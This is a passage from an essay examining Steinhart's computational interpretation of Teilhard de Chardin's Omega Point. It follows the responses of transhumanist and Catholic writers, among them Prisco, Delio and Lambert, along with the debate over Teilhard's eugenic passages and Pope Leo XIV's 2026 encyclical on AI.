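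A cosmic civilisation would also have to recover programs that nobody had recorded. Steinhart's answer, taken from Moravec and Tipler, is to run every possible program, since those of the dead will be among them. No ordinary computer could do this, even for very short programs. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible programs of 300 bits (fewer than forty typed characters), and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An infinite machine could run them all, but it would also run people who never existed, including countless near-copies of each dead person with one memory changed. Steinhart speaks of recovering "every past intelligent living thing", but no one could tell from the programs which people had actually lived.

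It would also recreate suffering. If a simulated person is a real person, an exact simulation of human history repeats every famine and act of torture, and running all programs adds histories much worse than ours. A civilisation could avoid some of this by starting each program at the moment of the person's death and running it in a better world. It would still need to choose which programs to run, and could no longer claim to have simulated everything.

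The two motives in Steinhart's argument therefore conflict, because a civilisation's desire to know everything would give it a reason to simulate the terrible histories, while its ethics would give it a reason not to. Steinhart describes his argument as one of the scenarios in Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, but Bostrom left open the possibility that advanced civilisations choose not to simulate their ancestors, perhaps because they have recognised that it is wrong. Steinhart gives no reason of his own for thinking that a cosmic civilisation would be ethical, and instead refers readers to Tipler. A civilisation moved only by curiosity could simulate human beings without doing anything to help them, so the dead would live again without being saved.

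Even a kind civilisation might bring back only a copy. Steinhart says in his interview with Sudduth that "nobody survives death" and that a copy is never identical with its original, but he promises that you can live again, because your program can run again. In a 2007 conference paper, according to his abstract, he tried to explain how a replica could still be the same person. He defends stage theory, which holds that a person at one moment is never strictly identical with the person at the next. On this view, the two are the same person because they are related in the right way, and a replica can be related to the dead person in that way too.

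The theory is coherent, and it may comfort people who already think of their lives as a series of connected stages. It probably won't satisfy anyone who hopes to wake up after death in a stricter sense. It also allows several replicas to be the same person as the one who died, and Steinhart's Omega Point contains a great many replicas.

### Persons who simulate one another

In Steinhart's version of the Omega Point, every resurrected person has the power of an accelerating universal machine. Each person runs their own program and also runs everyone else's as sub-programs. Everyone is therefore present in everyone else as "a living image", though all remain distinct programs.

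Steinhart compares this with an example from the American philosopher Josiah Royce, in which a perfect map of England is laid out on the ground in England. Because the map is part of England, it must include a map of itself, which must include another, and so on without end. If England is 580 kilometres long and the scale is one to a thousand, the first map is 580 metres long, the second is 58 centimetres and the third is about half a millimetre. There could also be many such maps, each made from a different perspective and containing all the others. England represents what Royce called the Absolute Self, and the maps represent the lesser selves within it. Steinhart equates the Absolute Self with the Omega Point.

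Royce published the map example in 1899, in a supplementary essay to *The World and the Individual*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce Collection*, the philosopher Charles Peirce pointedly criticised Royce's use of logic in that work, and Royce then studied mathematical logic and reconsidered his central arguments. The map is coherent if space is infinitely divisible. The nested maps shrink toward a single point, which lies exactly on the place it represents. On real ground the series would have to stop, because the fifth map would be only a few atoms long.

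A map can contain itself all at once, but a computer has to build its simulations step by step. An ordinary machine with a time limit cannot simulate itself within that limit, because simulating a step takes longer than performing it. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) treats this problem in general terms. An accelerating machine can run another machine's whole program alongside its own. If two resurrected people, Anna and Ben, run on such machines, Anna's can spend every other step simulating Ben and still go through every step of both programs within two seconds. If Ben's machine does the same for Anna, the Ben inside Anna contains another Anna, who lags behind the real one and contains another Ben, and so on.

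Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proved that an ordinary computer simulating its own universe cannot avoid a similar delay. It can compute the state of the whole universe, itself included, at a chosen future moment, but it can't finish until after that moment has passed.

Endless mutual simulation is therefore well defined if everyone sees the others after a slight delay. It can be contradictory if everyone has to see the others as they are at that instant, which is what Steinhart's image of people as perfect mirrors suggests. Suppose Ben copies the position of Anna's hand, and Anna does the opposite of Ben. If Ben's hand is down, Anna's must be up, so Ben's must be up. If Ben's hand is up, Anna's must be down, so Ben's must be down. No position of their hands satisfies both rules, however fast the computers are.

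Game theorists face the same regress when each player tries to predict the other by simulation. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided the contradiction with an imaginary device that answers questions about the machines that consult it, some of them at random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extended the method to players who must learn both the game and one another's strategies. With such a device, Anna and Ben could hold consistent beliefs about each other, but those beliefs would be probabilities. Anna would know that Ben had an even chance of raising his hand, but not whether he would.

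Steinhart might answer that the Omega Point is a final state, in which all the delays have run out. But then, as with the lamp, if Anna and Ben keep changing in response to each other, their earlier states don't determine their final ones. The model works only if everyone eventually settles into a fixed state, and Steinhart gives no reason to expect that they will.

Steinhart's claim that the resurrected run one another in their imaginations also raises a moral difficulty. If running a body-program is enough to bring back the dead, then the Ben whom Anna runs in her imagination is also a person, and he depends on her machine. Wolpert regards the question of which identical instance is "really" you as meaningless, but Ben would still have reason to care how Anna treats the instance she is running.

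### Teilhard's Omega and Steinhart's later work

Steinhart quotes a passage from *The Phenomenon of Man* in which Teilhard defends himself against the charge of pantheism, the view that God and the universe are the same. Teilhard writes that the centre that unites the universe must be "pre-existing and transcendent". People become one with God through "the differentiating and communicating action of love", not by God turning into everything. Steinhart says this has a "remarkably clear and elegant" computational interpretation.

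Steinhart's model preserves the differences between persons, which Teilhard cared about a great deal. The network also exists from the start, since it underlies physics. But Steinhart defines Omega as the final state of that network, whereas Teilhard's Omega already exists and draws the universe toward it. The model also lacks love. A complete simulation gives Anna perfect knowledge of Ben, but she could use that knowledge to hurt him. According to Delio, Teilhard thought that things exist because they are united, whereas Steinhart's persons are complete programs before they meet.

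Steinhart soon developed a theory of resurrection that didn't require a cosmic civilisation. In *The Revision Theory of Resurrection*, also from 2008, he proposed that every person belongs to a branching tree of increasingly perfect counterparts who live in increasingly perfect universes. He based the theory on a proposal by the philosopher John Hick and argued that the New Testament supports the idea of such counterparts. *Your Digital Afterlives* (2014) examined personality capture, uploading and promotion to a higher level of simulation, then developed a further computational theory of life after death.

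These later books are not Christian. Steinhart writes "I am an atheist" in his summary of *Believing in Dawkins* (2020), and in *Atheistic Platonism* (2022) he describes the foundations of reality as eternal, rational and "utterly mindless". He still expects people to live again and to rise through transhuman and superhuman stages, and in a 2019 chapter on spiritual naturalism, the ideal end of the cosmos is an Omega Point.

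## How did transhumanists and religious scholars respond?

An early response came from Giulio Prisco, who was not a neutral reviewer because he was president of the Italian Transhumanist Association and a director of the institute that published the journal. Prisco (2009), in *Teilhard and Transhumanism*, recommended the article as "a good and accessible summary" for readers who already knew Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil. He said Steinhart was "hardly the first" to connect Teilhard with transhumanism, but named no predecessors. He also repeated, without questioning it, the claim that Teilhard was the first to discuss a Singularity.

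Prisco was more interested in resurrection than in who had the ideas first. He thought it was the religious idea that most transhumanists found hardest to accept, perhaps because they had struggled to escape a religious upbringing and feared slipping back. He had illustrated it in a short video using the Game of Life, in which a pattern that is certain to be destroyed lives again as a copy in a friendlier environment. He also cited R. Michael Perry, whose book *Forever for All* looks forward to bringing back everyone who has ever lived through engineering, without supernatural help. Prisco thought Teilhard "would not disagree", which is doubtful because Teilhard expected Christ to complete what human beings leave unfinished. Prisco still believed that engineered resurrection could bring transhumanists and believers closer, although he conceded that most transhumanists dislike the idea of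 resurrection and most believers object to achieving it by engineering.

A reader named David doubted that Christianity in its present popular form could adapt. He wrote that it would have to redefine righteousness as promoting the growth of the noosphere and replace the Fall from Grace with a "Rise toward Grace". Prisco had little hope for the churches either, because he thought they mainly wanted to stay in power. He said he cared about the well-being of the billions of people who call themselves Christians. His aim was more modest than that of Steinhart, who wanted allies to help transhumanists withstand a political attack. Christians who read Teilhard privately would do little to help with that unless they also changed their churches.

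### "More being"

Ilia Delio, a Catholic sister and theologian at Villanova University, responded to Steinhart by name in a 2012 article, *Transhumanism or Ultrahumanism?* She quoted his opening claim that Teilhard argued for the ethical use of technology to take humanity beyond "the limitations of natural biology". She thought Teilhard wanted "to deepen the whole biological process of life" rather than transcend biological limits through technology. The P2P Foundation's page *Ultrahumanism* reproduces the central passage of her article.

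Delio (2020), in *Suffering and Sacrifice in an Unfinished Universe*, supported the objection more fully. She again cites Steinhart and accepts his claim that Teilhard foresaw human and machine intelligence converging in the noosphere, but she disagrees with him about the purpose of that convergence. She uses Teilhard's distinction between "well being", which material progress can supply, and "more being", which comes from growth in consciousness and spirit. On this account, a computer network gives people more being when it joins them to one another, and the extra information it carries matters much less. A gain in intelligence without a gain in love would not count as progress toward Omega.

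Delio also disagrees with transhumanists about suffering. They hope to abolish it, but she thinks it can turn people toward others who suffer, and that Teilhard saw it as part of how love grows in an unfinished universe. She points out that Bostrom has named Nietzsche as an inspiration, although Nietzsche thought that people who avoid suffering have nothing to create. She concludes that Teilhard is closer to Nietzsche than to Bostrom. Her argument does not imply that people should leave preventable pain alone. Delio herself allows that biomedical enhancements can improve life, and Teilhard wanted medicine to master disease.

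Delio's account of Teilhard's methods does not fit everything he wrote. She writes that he did not anticipate "the perfection of being through artificial means", yet in 1947 he hoped for artificial changes to heredity and the living brain. Delio could reply that a better brain is only a form of well-being, which people may use for union or against it. That reply would preserve her account of his goal, which good evidence supports. In an essay on what he called "Super-humanity", Teilhard told his readers to look for it in "super-socialised aggregations" rather than in individuals with more developed brains. But altering the body would then be one of the means to that goal, and Steinhart's opening claim was largely about means.

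Delio also contrasts Teilhard with the transhumanist goal of "individual perfection". The contrast applies to someone who hopes to upload their mind and live forever, but it does not fit Steinhart well, because his Omega Point joins everyone to everyone else. Her emphasis on love is a better objection to him.

The two sides interpret the word "ultrahuman" differently. Steinhart equates Teilhard's ultrahuman with the transhuman. For Delio, it means a person of higher consciousness, linked to other minds and hearts through what she calls "the electronic brain", and she later described transhumanism versus ultrahumanism as "Teilhard's key distinction". But according to Lambert's *Teilhard de Chardin et le « transhumain »* (2020), the word "transhumanism" never appears in Teilhard's writings, so he cannot have drawn the distinction in those terms.

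### "Transhumain" and eugenics

Dominique Lambert, of the University of Namur in Belgium, works independently on the same question and does not cite Steinhart. Drawing partly on research by the historians Olivier Dard and Alexandre Moatti into the origins of the word, Lambert finds several related terms in Teilhard:

- In October 1937 he finished the essay *L'Énergie humaine*, which contains the phrase "sujet total transhumain", a total transhuman subject.
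- In February 1949, answering a UNESCO inquiry about democracy, he used the verb "transhumaniser", for human beings going to the very end of themselves.
- In September 1949 he wrote of "trans-hominisation" in a religious context.
- In April 1950 he used "transhumain" again, in an essay whose title speaks of the "ultra-humain".

Teilhard probably returned to these words in the late 1940s partly because of Julian Huxley, who became his friend in 1946. The 1950 essay does not prove that Teilhard meant the same thing by both words, but it suggests that the sharp opposition between them was a later invention. Lambert's findings also limit Steinhart's case. Because Teilhard never used the word "transhumanism", Lambert infers that he did not want to found a philosophy or a movement, and warns against linking him too quickly with today's transhumanists. But Lambert agrees with Steinhart that Teilhard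 was one of the first to think about a deep transformation of humanity, both individual and collective.

The 1937 essay also contains Teilhard's most troubling proposals. He wanted biology and medicine to conquer disease and sterility, and also to bring out "a superior human type" through means including selection, control of the sexes, hormones and hygiene. He thought people should try everything, though under the supervision of carefully organised research. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he called for a "nobly human" eugenics, of both individuals and society, to replace the brute forces of natural selection.

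Teilhard is harsher elsewhere in the essay. He asks how far the development of the strong should take precedence over the preservation of the weak, and how to reconcile care for the wounded with "the higher necessities of the attack". He also asks how to judge hospitals' efforts to save what is often only "un déchet de vie", a waste product of life.

Lambert does not accuse Teilhard of despising the sick. Teilhard had written in 1933 about the meaning and value of suffering, and he condemned communism and National Socialism for offering the termite mound in place of brotherhood. Eugenics also attracted other Christian thinkers of the time. Between 1942 and 1949, eight Jesuit censors in Rome, Lyon and Louvain examined successive manuscripts of *The Phenomenon of Man*. They raised difficulties about evil, the creation of man and the relation of spirit to matter, but none of them commented on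 the eugenics. By contrast, Pius XII told a congress of geneticists in 1953 that he and his predecessor had declared eugenic sterilisation contrary to natural law.

Lambert argues that Teilhard contradicts himself when he measures progress by the success of the strong but also bases evolution on charity and on the worth of every person, weak or strong. Lambert thinks Teilhard's own work can resolve the contradiction. If charity is the test of any change to human beings, and if human beings have a destiny in Christ that they did not invent, eugenics has no place.

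Teilhard's passage about hospitals makes Lambert's cure harder to apply, although a defender might say that Teilhard was only asking questions, such as "In what does true charity consist?" The passage goes on to suggest balancing care for the individual neighbour with a "higher passion", which comes from faith in the superior personality that he expected evolution to produce on Earth. So his doubts about caring for the weak come partly from his hope for a united humanity, which Delio and Lambert want to keep. To remove the eugenics, a follower of Teilhard has to add a rule that the future whole never outweighs a living person. Teilhard's emphasis on persons supports such a rule, but in 1937 he did not apply it consistently.

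This evidence complicates Steinhart's account as well. Steinhart counts Teilhard's support for genetic technology as a reason to read him, and says he favoured its ethical use. Teilhard did ask for safeguards, but they concern how carefully the research should proceed and do not protect a patient whom someone else regards as waste. He also differs from transhumanists in principle. They want people to be free to choose enhancement for themselves, whereas he was thinking about improving the species, and Lambert suspects that even a well-meaning eugenics involves some coercion. A transhumanist who quotes Teilhard on genetics to a Christian audience will probably be asked about these passages.

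### Teilhard among the theologians

Theologians had meanwhile begun to discuss Teilhard and enhancement more widely. Two of the thirteen chapters in Cole-Turner's 2011 collection *Transhumanism and Transcendence* are about him. Michael Burdett groups him with Francis Bacon and the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov as Christians who favoured improving humanity through technology. David Grumett's chapter is titled *Transformation and the End of Enhancement*. Delio used the same two terms in her 2020 article, where she wrote that Teilhard's vision is "not about enhancement but transformation".

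Kyle Hubbard, who reviewed the collection for the *Christian Scholar's Review*, was not persuaded by Burdett's argument that Christian tradition contains many positions on technological transcendence and so allows responses other than simple hostility. Hubbard replied that three unconnected "theological outliers" do not make a tradition. This reply also has some force against Steinhart, because Teilhard's example shows that a Christian can hold views close to transhumanism but is little evidence of how many would. Hubbard found that most of the other contributors shared the transhumanists' dissatisfaction with human limits but objected to their methods. They complained that transhumanists undervalue the body and expect engineering to bring about a future that Christians await from God.

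Villegas's (2023) doctoral dissertation on digital immortality, *The desire to upload*, comes nearer to Steinhart's position. It compares transhumanist ideas with the theologies of Teilhard and the German Protestant Jürgen Moltmann. Villegas concludes that the real conflict is over supernaturalism, the degree to which God intervenes in history and directs it, and that transhumanists can therefore find common ground with Christian naturalists. Steinhart had recommended much the same allies. The dissertation's bibliography does not list his article, although it includes a volume he co-edited on the Singularity.

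The dissertation's three examiners included Cole-Turner and James Hughes, who had reported the surveys of transhumanists, a small example of the contact Steinhart wanted. Teilhard himself may not belong with the naturalists, because his Omega is transcendent and already exists. Villegas notes that Max More, who founded the extropian branch of transhumanism, believes in perpetual progress with no final goal and rejects Teilhard's convergence on God. This counts against Steinhart's suggestion that transhumanists commonly work within Teilhard's framework.

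### A test in 2026

Steinhart expected Christianity and transhumanism to meet soon, "in a fateful way". In his conclusion, which Prisco quotes, Steinhart says the two sides might denounce each other, each attacking "a cartoon version of the other", which could be fatal for transhumanism in the West. Or transhumanists might draw on Teilhard to study what they share with Christians and answer criticism diplomatically.

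Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical allows a partial test, although it is mainly about artificial intelligence and the disputants do not mention Steinhart. Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). By Delio's account, the pope discusses transhumanism by name and rejects the vision of a human-machine hybrid crossing into "a new evolutionary stage". He holds that people flourish through their limits, which make love and openness to God possible.

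Delio admired much of this, but in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026) she objects to the pope's call to "remain profoundly human" because it treats humanity as something finished that needs guarding. She argues that Teilhard's verb is "become". She also thinks Leo places God too far outside the human mind, so that people who have lost any sense of God within them start looking for it in a machine. In the longer version of her essay, the Center for Christogenesis' *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, she criticises Leo for making finitude a boundary that humanity may not cross. "We are ourselves what an earlier form became when it surpassed itself," she writes. That sentence would fit Steinhart's argument, although in 2012 Delio had criticised him for making Teilhard too eager to go beyond biology.

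Delio quotes only part of Pope Leo's sentence. In the English version LaPresse (2026) published, Leo speaks of "lovingly safeguarding" a humanity that God has given and "revealed in its fullness in Christ". The first phrase supports Delio's view that Leo is protecting something already given, but the second is the basis for a different reading.

The Irish Catholic writer Seán O'Conaill takes up that reading in *Does 'Humanness' Evolve'?*. He argues that Leo wants people to keep changing through their relationship with Christ, and does not use "remain" to mean that they should stand still. He then objects to Delio that if humanness itself evolved, the first Christians could not have become as human as later generations, and we would fall short of our descendants. Jesus too would have lacked whatever humanness had yet to evolve. O'Conaill finds this absurd, and concludes that the life of Jesus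 settled once and for all what it is to be fully human.

His argument works against anyone who thinks better technology makes better human beings. It is less effective against Teilhard, who identified the goal of evolution with Christ. On Lambert's interpretation, the "transhuman" is therefore a person who grows more like Christ. In a reply under O'Conaill's article, Joe O'Leary suggested that Jesus needed only to be a real human being to save others, and that the Gospels are a seed capable of "stupendous further growth". O'Conaill answered that technology could as easily lead the world to barbarity as to fraternity, and that *The Phenomenon of Man* was among the last books he would reach for in a crisis.

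Steinhart was right that a clash was coming, at least over doctrine, since a pope has now rejected a central transhumanist hope in an encyclical. But the people arguing over it have not taken the sides he expected. Delio uses Teilhard to criticise the pope, but she agrees with him in rejecting what she calls the transhumanist fantasy of escaping the body. Her reading of Teilhard gives transhumanists no support on uploading. Teilhard's better standing in Rome has not helped them either. William Eidle, a reader of Delio's essay, quoted a March 2025 message in which Pope Francis called Teilhard's dialogue with the sciences "daring and inspiring", though partial and unfinished. In the same message, Francis warned that "it will not be technology that saves us".

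Steinhart had also hoped that Christians would teach transhumanists more about social justice. OLA Ireland's *A Reflection on Magnifica Humanitas and the deeper question*, an unsigned reply to Delio from a missionary congregation that works in West Africa, offers a lesson of that kind. The writer, who grew up in South Africa and uses AI tools, objects that Leo and Delio both pass over a prior question about how companies are building AI, quickly and for profit, while the communities with the least power to question it already live with the results. Social media came with similar promises of connection, but in Africa it spread disinformation through systems that local people had not helped build. In the writer's view, Delio's hope for the noosphere comes from "an educated, connected, largely Western interior world". The same objection applies to Steinhart's plan for a planet of computronium.
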